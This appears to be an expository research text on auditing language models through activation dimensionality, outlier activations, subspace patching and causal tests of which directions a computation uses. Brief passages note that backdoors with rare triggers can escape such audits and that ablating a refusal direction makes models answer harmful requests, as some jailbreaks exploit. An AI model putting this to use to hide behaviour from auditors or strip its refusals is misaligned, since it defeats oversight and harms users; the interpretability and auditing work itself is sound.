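An auditor can run a more controlled version of this comparison on a single layer. The auditor first calculates the limits, which are the number of units, the number of distinct prompts minus one, and the value for random activity. It also helps to count the templates, topics, languages and answer formats in the prompts, because even a large set of prompts can be repetitive.

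When the inputs vary along a scale, the auditor can calculate neural task complexity itself. Gurnee and colleagues studied character counts from 1 to 150. If the similarity between activation patterns fell off smoothly, as it did in the monkeys, and reached 37% for counts 20 characters apart, the bound would be 0.8 × 150/20, or 6.

The auditor then adds one kind of variety to the prompts at a time, keeping the number of prompts constant so that the small-sample bias changes as little as possible. With 480 prompts at every step, the corrected participation ratio might be 12 for one customer-service template, 35 for many customer-service templates, 110 for many topics in English, and 190 after adding other languages and computer code. If adding unusual formats and attempts to manipulate the model raises it only to 200, the ratio has nearly stopped rising with these kinds of variety. An auditor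 who stopped at 35 would have measured only the range of customer-service questions, and an explanation built on those prompts might fail on the others.

The ratio can stay the same while the directions change, so the auditor should also measure overlap. To do this, the auditor takes the directions that account for 95% of the variance at one step and calculates how much of the next step's variance they account for. A fresh sample of the old kind of prompt provides the baseline, because directions fitted to one sample usually account for somewhat less of the variance in another. If the old directions account for 85% of the variance for fresh customer-service prompts but 55% for prompts on many topics, the new topics use directions that the old prompts barely revealed. Reading the individual prompts that fit worst may reveal a rare direction that the average hides.

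Shuffled controls help to explain a high or rising count:

- Shuffling each unit's values separately across prompts, as in parallel analysis, gives a ratio for uncorrelated units. If the real ratio is close to it, the auditor has too few prompts to detect much structure.
- Putting the words of each prompt in random order keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the meaning. If the ratio still rises from step to step, the new dimensions may reflect new words more than new kinds of computation.
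- Pooling the prompts from all the steps and dividing them at random into sets of 480 gives sets that are equally varied. Their ratios show how much difference to expect from chance.

The first and third controls should use the same version of the ratio, corrected or uncorrected, as the real measurement. The auditor can then record the result in one of four ways.

| Result | What probably limits the count | What the auditor can report |
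|---|---|---|
| Close to the number of units, far below the number of prompts | The size of the layer or of the recorded sample | The activity fills most of the recorded space |
| Close to the number of prompts or to the shuffled control | Too few prompts | The layer may have many more dimensions |
| Far below both numbers, but rising as the prompts become more varied | Narrow prompts | A separate count for each set of prompts |
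| Far below both numbers, and steady as the prompts become more varied | Possibly the model | Evidence of a restriction, for the kinds of prompt tested |

### When the model really is simple

A steady, low count may be a real property of the network. Gauthaman and colleagues describe a view that the visual cortex discards dimensions from one stage to the next to keep its representations stable, though their own results point the other way. Fadanni and colleagues note that low-dimensional codes resist noise better, while high-dimensional ones are easier for later stages to read. Gao and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which the low-dimensional patterns in monkeys' motor cortex constrained what the animals could learn. This is stronger evidence than a low count, because a simple task does not by itself explain why other patterns are hard to learn.

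Fadanni and colleagues' small artificial networks were also consistently simple. They trained ten networks separately on each of several tasks that required responding in the direction of a stimulus or opposite to it, and the intrinsic dimension was always between 2.2 and 2.6. But each network was trained only on its own task, so it makes little sense to ask whether the network or its inputs were simple. A language model is trained on a vast range of text, so a low dimension count on a few kinds of prompt is much weaker evidence that the whole model is simple.

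A dimension count taken on a narrow range of inputs can still be the right one if the model will receive only those inputs. If a company's software lets a model receive only order numbers and menu choices, the auditor should measure the model on those. Once customers can type whatever they like, that measurement covers only part of what the model may do.

### Why text has no correlation length

Time and angle can be measured on a scale, so Gao and colleagues could average over all pairs of moments the same interval apart. Their bound depends on that averaging, and prompts have no obvious equivalent scale. "Cancel my order" and "Do not cancel my order" differ by only two words but have opposite meanings, while two requests with no words in common may mean the same thing. An auditor could use another language model to measure the distance between prompts, but the bound would then depend on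 that model's measure of similarity. If the auditor used the audited model's own activations, the bound on that model's dimensions would depend partly on the model itself.

Variety is just as hard to define. Cowley and colleagues warn that counting components in the pixels measures only one aspect of an image's complexity, and that others may matter more to the neurons. For text, even the number of topics depends on how finely someone divides them, since "chemistry" could count as one topic or fifty.

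The smoothness assumption may also fail. A backdoor that responds to one exact phrase changes activity suddenly, and a correlation length estimated from ordinary prompts would not reveal it. The auditor can report which kinds of prompt they tried and how many dimensions each added, but cannot calculate how many an untried kind would add.

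## Measuring a language model's activations

Two auditors who run the same prompts through the same model can report very different dimension counts, because each has to decide which activation vectors to analyse and whether to rescale them first. A model with 32 layers, for example, produces 32,000 residual-stream vectors from a 1,000-token document.

These decisions help explain why recent studies seem to contradict each other about the middle layers. In some, dimensionality rises towards the middle of the model and then falls, as in Chun and colleagues' corrected estimates for Llama 3. In others, the middle layers collapse almost to a single dimension.

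Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found the collapse in only some of their 25 models. They recorded the residual stream at target words in ordinary sentences and counted how many principal components were needed to explain fixed shares of the variance. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, the count declined gradually with depth and stayed in the hundreds. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two components were enough to explain 50 to 90% of the variance, and the count rose again only in the last few layers.

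The activations retained information about the words even though the dimension count collapsed. Halfway through Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", 87% of the time. Two directions could hardly separate so many words, so much of the information must lie in directions that account for little of the variance.

### How one token can hide the others

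The collapse coincided with a few very large activations. The largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, while those in Llama 3 8B did not exceed about 40. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes such values as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. They occur in a few units at a single token position, usually the first, and hardly change from one input to the next. In many models, the first token is a special marker that opens every text.

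Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a token must dominate the spectrum. If *M* is the squared length of its vector and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors, the leading direction holds at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the total squared length. If one direction holds a share *p* of that total, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/*p*².

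Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then *M* is 10,000 and *R* is 999, so the leading direction holds at least 91% of the total. The participation ratio is at most 1.21, however much the other 999 vectors vary. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as the others, the ratio is at most 1.002.

Centring does not solve this problem. The mean of the 1,000 vectors contains only a thousandth of the massive one, so subtracting the mean leaves the massive vector almost unchanged. Centring removes only what all the vectors share, such as the mean direction that dominates the uncentred embeddings in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026).

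To test whether massive activations cause the collapse, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented one from forming in Llama 3 8B. They removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token (the feed-forward block processes each token separately). Their entropy measure, which is low when one direction dominates, normally dropped to 0.02, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 after the intervention. They interpret the middle layers as a phase in which the model compresses its representations. However, their measurement includes the first token, so the drop doesn't show that the other tokens' vectors became less varied.

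The experiment also suggests that some of the difference between model families may come from which tokens Li and Subramani sampled. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector is at least 100 times as long as the others. That token is an opening marker, and Li and Subramani recorded only words, so their data left it out. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia add no such marker by default, so the first token comes from the first word of the sentence, which may be one of the recorded words.

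### Reporting results with and without outliers

Sometimes a single unit has a large variance across ordinary tokens. Reblitz-Richardson found that one unit of Llama 3.1 accounts for 32% of the residual stream's variance at positions within the content of a prompt. By the same rule as before, the participation ratio at those positions cannot exceed 1/0.32², or about 10. Adding an independent unit with 32% of the total variance to the invented layer would lower its ratio from 48 to 9.

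*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports milder outliers in centred activations from 100 prompts. The largest unit held 9% of the variance on average, with a range of 1% to 17% across models. The ratio can be at most 123 when the largest unit holds 9% of the variance, and at most 35 when it holds 17%.

An auditor can reduce the effect of outliers in several ways:

- Leaving out massive tokens works when the large values occur at only a few positions. It does nothing about a unit that varies strongly everywhere.
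- *Latent Performance Profiling* clips the five most variable units at three standard deviations from their means. This removes rare extreme values, but it hardly changes a unit whose values are all widely spread.
- Standardising, which means dividing each unit by its standard deviation, gives every unit the same variance. It also amplifies units that barely vary, and the result depends on the choice of axes.
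- Dividing each token's vector by its own length gives a massive token no more weight than any other. Most transformers do something similar before a layer reads the residual stream. An outlier unit that is large at every token remains.

Each adjustment slightly changes what the ratio measures, so the auditor should report the ratio before and after. At the token where Llama 3.1 is about to answer a chat prompt, Reblitz-Richardson measured a ratio of 10.2 from the raw activations and 14.2 after standardising them. The outlier unit matters much less at that token than within the prompt's content.

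Massive activations are still relevant to an audit when the dimension count excludes them. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed them, the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, stopped concentrating on the first token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also notes that removing these activations can make a model perform worse.

The auditor should also check what a reported ratio was calculated from. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) calculates the ratio from the energy of each unit inside the feed-forward blocks instead of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and reports about 1,000 effective dimensions in the middle layers of one model. This version ignores correlations between units, so ten units that always had the same value would count as ten dimensions, not one.

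### Measuring only the last token

Many studies avoid the massive first token by recording only the last token of each prompt. That token's vector can include information from every earlier token, and the model uses it to predict the next one. However, the result describes only that position and can differ at others. For example, the ratio Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo-3 was more than four times as high at the end of the user's request as at the marker just before the answer.

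Joshi and colleagues measured activations at the last token of multiple-choice questions in their 28 models. In each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the feed-forward block's output and of the residual stream after that output is added. The dimension of the feed-forward output typically rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The residual stream's dimension changed more smoothly. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 4,096.

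To see at which layer a model settled on an answer, Joshi and colleagues converted each layer's residual stream directly into a prediction. The accuracy of these predictions often rose sharply at or just after the layer where dimension peaked. They describe this as a correlation, not a cause, and their other results support that caution. On arithmetic problems, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise after a low point in dimension rather than a peak. Last-layer dimension fell as prompts included more worked examples, but it correlated only weakly with accuracy within the Llama family, and not at all across all the models that beat the baseline.

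Baroni, Cheng and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026). They applied TwoNN to the last token in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One set of sentences joined four clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". A matching set used "that", nesting each clause inside the previous one. The nested sentences had the higher dimension in all six models from around the middle-layer peak onwards.

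Another comparison shows that the position of the last token matters. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", and it had the higher dimension in the earlier layers. After the peak, the curves merged or, in four of the six models, crossed, so that the easier sentence had the higher dimension. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this is because only the easier sentence ends inside a nested clause. If so, an auditor would be measuring where a sentence ends as well as how complex it is.

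Dimension also increased with text length. It was highest for the 100-word passages, lower for the 18-word sentences with four clauses, and lowest for the sets with texts of 8 to 13 words. An auditor who compares short customer questions with long legal documents should therefore match their lengths before attributing a difference in dimension to their subject matter.

### Nouns, prepositions and the size of a neighbourhood

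Intrinsic dimension also depends on how many different words the samples end with. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, studied this effect in Qwen3-8B and seven other models. Each data set had 10,000 passages cut off at a noun, and the number of different final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000 across data sets. They estimated intrinsic dimension with Gride, which compares the distances from a point to its *k*th and (*k*/2)th nearest neighbours.

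Vectors for the same word in different contexts tend to lie close together. With *N* passages and *n* different final words, each word appears *N*/*n* times. If *k* is smaller than this number, all the neighbours can be vectors for the same word, so the estimate describes how context changes that word's vector. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. In the global regime, *k* is much larger than *N*/*n*, so the neighbours must include other words and the estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to one another.

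The switch between the two begins when

*n* = *N*/*k*.

With 10,000 passages and a *k* of 128, this is about 78 different words. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the data at all six values of *k* the team tried, from 16 to 512. Data sets with fewer different words had higher dimensions below the switch and lower dimensions above it.

Uneven sampling can reverse a comparison between two groups of words. In an ordinary sample, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. The sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns, with about four passages each, but only 43 prepositions, with about 233 passages each. With *k* at 128, the estimate for nouns mostly reflected differences between words, while the estimate for prepositions mostly reflected differences between uses of the same word. When Osman and colleagues gave both groups 25 words with 400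 passages each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point, so it stays in the local regime whenever most final words appear more than a few times. Prompts built from a template often all end in the same token. For example, the arithmetic problems that Joshi and colleagues used all end in "A:". Estimates from such prompts cannot measure how the model arranges different words.

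What the estimator compares can also change with depth. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a word's closest neighbours were other examples of that word. In the last layers, the proportion fell to between 20 and 40% for the most varied data sets. A rise in estimated dimension in those layers may come from this change.

### How local dimension can fall while global dimension rises

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters represent time spans. They used short sentences about decisions that contained phrases such as "this afternoon" or "in five years". TwoNN, a local measure of dimension, fell with depth in five of the seven models, while the effective rank, a global measure, rose.

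For sentences about the near future, the average TwoNN estimate fell from 15.1 in the first third of Pythia-12B to 9.9 in the last third, and from 13.5 to 10.4 in Gemma 2 2B. It also fell clearly in Qwen3-1.7B, less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B, and barely in Qwen3-14B, from 11.7 to 11.2. In the other two models, the estimate rose by about one.

Both trends can be real. Suppose that in an early layer the points form a cloud that extends equally in 12 directions. Local and global measures then both give about 12. In a later layer, the points form 50 tight clusters that each extend in 10 directions, with their centres spread over 49 others. TwoNN compares points within a cluster and gives about 10, while a measure based on the whole spectrum gives about 50. Gupta and Shenk describe their result similarly, with points packed into simpler neighbourhoods while the spectrum as a whole spreads out.

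The effective rank may also rise because of directions that hold almost no variance. Gupta and Shenk calculate it from singular values, which give weak directions more weight than eigenvalues would. If one direction holds 99% of the variance and 100 others share the remaining 1% equally, the effective rank is 20. If 400 directions share that 1%, the effective rank is 103. The participation ratio is 1.02 in both cases.

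The participation ratio in their data was close to one in the middle layers of most models, so the increase in effective rank probably reflects many weak directions. These directions may well be important, as the probes in Pythia suggest, but the increase does not show that the strong activity became more complex.

Another of Gupta and Shenk's results is less convincing. When they gave the Qwen models unfinished sentences with no activity that implied a time span, the TwoNN estimate dropped to about two. The collection they drew on had 7,064 of these sentences, but only 711 were distinct, and "The individual is" appeared 584 times. Identical inputs produce nearly identical activations, so many of the nearest neighbours would have been copies. The low estimate probably reflects this repetition more than how the models represent time.

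### One dimension or 117

A participation ratio near one is far below the value Song, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They measured eight trained models of similar size and found a typical ratio of 117 in the second half of the layers.

| | Gupta and Shenk | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Eight, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B |
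| Text | Thousands of short sentences | 96 books, papers and government reports, up to 16,384 tokens each |
| Vectors analysed together | All those from one type of sentence | All those from one document |
| Centring | None in the formula | Subtract the document's mean |
| Massive tokens | No removal described | Remove the first 16 positions, the last position and any vector over 8 times the median length |
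| Participation ratio | Close to 1 in the middle layers | About 117 in the second half |

The choice of models probably doesn't explain the gap, because Song and colleagues included two of the Qwen2.5 models in which Li and Subramani saw the middle layers collapse. If the participation ratio is 117, any two directions together hold at most 13% of the variance, yet Li and Subramani found one or two holding at least half. The same model can therefore appear nearly one-dimensional or highly varied. Chat training doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the one chat-trained model among the eight followed nearly the same path as the seven base models.

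The short, similar sentences probably lowered Gupta and Shenk's ratio, but they cannot explain a value of one. TwoNN estimated about 10 to 14 dimensions in the middle layers for the same kind of sentence, so the points did not lie along a line, and a single direction must have dominated the spectrum.

Either of the two differences in processing could produce such a direction. If the squared length of the mean vector were 50 times the total variance, skipping centring would reduce a ratio of 117 to 1.04. One massive token per thousand could have the same effect even with centring. To find out which difference was responsible, someone would have to run both procedures on the same model and text, changing one step at a time.

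The figure of 117 also depends on several choices. It measures only variation within a single document. The squared distance between one document's mean and the mean of the others was only about a tenth of the variance within a document, but the ratio for mixed text could still be much higher if different documents use different directions, as Amin found for topics. The same procedure gave 27 in the smaller Pythia-1.4B, whose context window is only 2,048 tokens.

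For an audit, the cleaned and centred ratio better describes how ordinary tokens vary. The raw ratio is still useful because it shows that one direction dominates and needs to be inspected separately.

### The same count without any training

Song and colleagues also measured 156 untrained networks, which they made by replacing the weights inside the models' layers with random numbers. In most of these networks, the number of dimensions rose above or fell below the trained models' range in later layers. But it stayed mainly within that range in eight of them, and in Pythia-1.4B before its first training step.

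A network with random layers can have activations with about as many dimensions as a working model's, even though it has learned nothing about how to continue a text. The number of directions in which activations vary is therefore a poor guide to how many the model's computation needs. None of these studies measured how many it needs, which might be far fewer or far more than 117, depending on the task.

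## Testing which dimensions the computation uses

To find out which dimensions a computation needs, an auditor has to change the activations and measure how the output changes. Variance is a poor guide to which dimensions matter, because later layers may not use a direction that varies a lot and may depend strongly on one that barely varies.

Take a layer with two uncorrelated directions, *a* with a variance of 100 and *b* with a variance of 1, and suppose the network's output is

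*y* = 0 × *a* + 1 × *b*.

Direction *a* holds 99% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.02. But the output depends only on direction *b*, so an auditor who followed the 99% rule would keep *a*, discard *b*, and get the same output for every input.

### Learned equally well, represented unequally

Trained networks can come close to this. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on held-out data. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and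 the hard one only about 5%. The output reads both properties from that layer in the same way, as a weighted sum, so the difference in variance doesn't mean that the easy property matters more.

Part of the gap arises because networks usually learn simple properties first. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a complex property in several ways, which spreads the property's variance over more directions. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly. A hidden behaviour with a rare and complicated trigger could therefore be hard to find among the leading components.

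An auditor can't correct for this by assuming that simple properties always dominate. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn.

### Keeping and removing directions

The simplest causal test keeps the top *k* principal components *v*ᵢ and replaces everything else with its average. If μ is the mean activation vector, the auditor replaces each vector *x* with

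*x*_keep = μ + Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (*v*ᵢ · (*x* − μ)) *v*ᵢ

and runs the rest of the model. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, two components were enough to report the easy property perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. An auditor who had tested only the easy property would have stopped at two.

Language models can fail this test badly. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) examined the final layer of the small version of GPT-2. Keeping only 32 directions raised the model's perplexity from 29.3 to 269, even though the layer's participation ratio is only 1.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so the reduced model had lost most of its ability to predict text. A 32-dimensional summary trained to reconstruct the activations did worse, with a perplexity of about 362.

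The model calculates its prediction from the residual stream after a final normalisation. In the small model Pythia-160M, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the first component held 64% of the variance just before this normalisation and 6% just after it. A component that dominates the raw residual stream can therefore account for little of the variance in the vector used for the prediction.

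The second test removes the same *k* directions and keeps the rest:

*x*_remove = *x* − Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (*v*ᵢ · (*x* − μ)) *v*ᵢ.

In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, this reversed the result, and the hard property survived better than the easy one.

Keeping only a set of directions tests whether they are sufficient for a behaviour, and removing them tests whether they are necessary. Directions can be sufficient without being necessary when a network stores the same information twice. Suppose two directions always have the same value, either 1 or −1, and the network answers "yes" if their sum is positive. Removing either one leaves every answer unchanged. An auditor who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither, so it helps to remove directions in groups too. A reduced model that reproduces the behaviour on familiar inputs can still fail on new ones.

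### Swapping activity between two inputs

A more specific test copies activity from one input to another. Suppose a model completes one sentence with "he" and another with "she". The auditor runs the first sentence, replaces its activity along a direction *v* with the activity from the second, and checks whether the answer changes. If *v* has length one and the two activation vectors are *h*₁ and *h*₂, the new vector is

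*h*₁ + (*v* · *h*₂ − *v* · *h*₁) *v*.

Researchers call this subspace patching. They often find *v* by distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until the swap produces the desired answer as reliably as possible.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that such a swap can succeed through a path the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with one input *x* and three hidden units, whose activations are *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x* for every input. The first unit doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is normally always 0, so the output gets its value from the third unit alone.

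Let the first input be 1 and the second 5, so that the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Swapping along the diagonal between the first and second units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Because the inputs differ in the first unit, which the output ignores, this swap sets the dormant second unit to 2, a value that no real input produces. The output therefore changes even though the third unit, which normally carries the answer, stays at 1.

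Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one name. In a sentence where Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, the right answer is "Mary". The researchers trained one direction in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the output of later weights, and repeated the swap to see how much it had depended on that part.

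| What they swapped | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

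A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. A feed-forward block in this model has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in those activations have no effect on the block's output. The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect without the part that lies in those directions, which suggests a dormant path. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues considered the residual stream less prone to the problem.

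Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the same check to the toy network's third unit, which both sides agreed was the correct direction. When they removed the part of it that later weights ignore, the swap moved the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect. They concluded that a faithful direction can overlap with directions that later weights ignore, because activations naturally vary along those too.

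Their calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction to length one. By that calculation, the misleading diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, so it would look better than the correct unit. With the rescaling that the swap formula requires, both the diagonal and the correct unit keep their full effect. The toy network's output weights read only one direction, and both candidates reduce to it, so the check can't distinguish them here. It can reveal more in GPT-2, whose feed-forward weights read up to 768 directions.

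Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because the feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself, because several components often contribute to one signal. If real examples were found, Wu and colleagues would regard them as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion."

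### What later work settled

Part of the dispute was about what to compare a swap with. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing it with a swap of the whole activation vector at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector. Swapping along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

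For example, suppose two inputs differ by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of both coordinates. Swapping the whole vector changes the output by 1. Swapping only along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis changes it by 1.207, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. A search that rewards the largest effect will choose the 22.5-degree direction, although the network's outputs for these two inputs differ by only 1.

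Tanyel and Ayvaz compared swapping a single direction, found by distributed alignment search, with swapping the whole vector in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last step before the output, swapping the direction found by the standard method typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of swapping the whole vector, depending on the model. When they trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect instead of maximising its own, the typical difference fell to 3%, so most of the excess came from the training goal. In six smaller models, they also tested 18,221 places before the last step, and the standard method had a larger effect than the whole-vector swap at 16,489 of them.

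This comparison casts doubt on Makelov and colleagues' feed-forward direction, which had a large effect where the whole activation had almost none. But the residual-stream direction they considered sound also had a larger effect than the whole activation, at 140.7% against 123.6%. The comparison would also miss the diagonal direction in their toy network, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole activation. An auditor should report the whole activation's effect next to that of any trained direction, but matching effects don't prove that the model normally uses the same mechanism.

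Swaps can also create combinations of activity that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often do this (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but not if it activates a hidden path.

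Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether searches exploit such paths by planting some in four language models. The paths were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. Three kinds of planted path pushed individual units outside their normal range. With these, distributed alignment search relied mainly on the planted paths in 81 to 100% of its successes on a task that required choosing "he" or "she". The share was often much lower for subject–verb agreement, especially in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was strong.

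In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on activity outside individual units' normal range. The one exception was subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes depended on such activity when the search had to avoid the leading component and the direction it would normally choose. So Makelov and colleagues were right that an optimiser will use a dormant path if one is available, but nobody has shown that such paths are common in unmodified models. They may also be hard to detect. Liu and Chen's check caught 80 to 94% of successes through planted paths that pushed units out of range, but no more than 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

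### Weighting directions by their effect

Instead of testing directions one by one, an auditor can rank them by how much they affect the output. For a single output and uncorrelated directions, the contribution of each direction is approximately

variance × (slope of the output along the direction)².

In the network at the start of this section, direction *a* scores 100 × 0² = 0 and *b* scores 1 × 1² = 1. If the output weight on *a* were 0.05 instead of zero, *a* would score 0.25 and account for a fifth of the output's variance.

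A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a small step in each direction of the model's activations changes these probabilities overall. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, pushing GPT-2's activations along the eight directions with the highest Fisher values changed the output by 6.0 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information). Pushing along eight random directions changed it by 0.56 nats, and pushing along the eight with the most variance changed it by 0.12.

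Despite this result, high-variance directions can still contribute on real inputs, because activations move much further along them and even a small slope can add up. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) also concludes that importance is spread broadly, which doesn't follow from its own definition and measurements. It defines importance as variance times sensitivity, and reports that variance in GPT-2 is highly concentrated while sensitivity is about the same across all 768 dimensions, so importance should be concentrated too. The paper's failed keep tests are better evidence that the high-variance directions are not enough.

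Looking at the slope separately from the product is useful in an audit. Makelov and colleagues' dormant unit has no variance, so its product is zero, but its slope of 2 shows that the unit could affect the output. Even the slope can be zero if a direction affects the output only above a threshold, as a backdoor might.

### One direction, or several

Several well-known studies have traced a behaviour to a single direction. The most discussed case is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in 2024. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

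*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found sets of up to five directions at right angles in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. Any mixture of them with no negative weights also controlled refusal. This shows that refusal can be controlled through more than one direction. It is weaker evidence that the models normally use five, because the directions were found by optimising for their effect, which can produce directions that work through unusual paths. Arditi and colleagues' direction is less likely to have this problem because it was the difference between two average activation vectors.

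*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated a direction for whether a request is harmful from one for whether the model refuses it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal without removing the model's representation of harm. An auditor who tracked only refusal would miss that the model still represents the request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. Removal tests showed that several components remained. The number of directions needed therefore depends partly on the test, since one may be enough to switch a behaviour on but turning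 it off completely takes more.

A model can also use more than one direction for simpler distinctions. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the leading principal component and the direction that distributed alignment search had found for choosing "he" or "she". A new search still changed the answer in 30% of cases, with no sign of out-of-range activity. When they excluded the top 32 principal components, this rate fell to 1%.

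### From one behaviour to the whole model

A test may find that a behaviour uses few dimensions only because the behaviour is narrowly defined. In most language models, the difference between any two tokens' scores is a weighted sum of the final normalised activations, so one direction determines it exactly, even if the computation that produced those activations was complicated. Other pairs of tokens depend on other directions. In a layer with 4,096 units, 1,000 behaviours that each use five directions could together use as few as five or as many as 4,096.

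The same problem arises when counting components instead of directions. Oskin asked how many feed-forward units and attention channels produce a single prediction in a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. Each component adds to or subtracts from the score of the predicted token, and across eighteen models the opposing contributions were typically seven times as large as the net result. If the net is 1, the components add 8 and subtract 7, for a total of 15. Explaining 90% of that total takes thousands of components, while the strongest few may add up to 90% of the net.

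By the net measure, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction. Removing 13 changed the answer, and keeping only eight at that position was enough to produce it. Keeping eight random components never produced the answer in 115 predictions. The model has 46,080 such components, so if no two predictions shared any of their eight, 5,760 predictions would use them all. The real sets probably overlap, but the small size of each set doesn't limit how many components the model uses in total.

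Causal tests can't give that limit either, because they confirm only the directions and behaviours that someone chose to test. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose candidates with tools such as PCA, which favour high-variance directions, and that a strong intervention on one mechanism can hide the contribution of another. Sparse autoencoders have a similar bias, since training rewards them for reproducing high-variance activity.

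In the two-direction network, *a* has no effect on the output *y* in any test. Suppose the network also has a second output that switches on only when *a* is more than 40 above its mean, or four standard deviations. If *a* is normally distributed, that happens on about three inputs in 100,000. An auditor who never tested the second output, or never ran one of those inputs, would discard *a* even though it controls that output.

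## Testing the explanation on inputs the audit did not use

A model reduced to a few directions can match the full model on familiar inputs but differ from it on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small transformers, starting with a task with an exact right answer.

### Four dimensions for matching brackets

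The task was to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The team trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 such sequences and scored it on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners.

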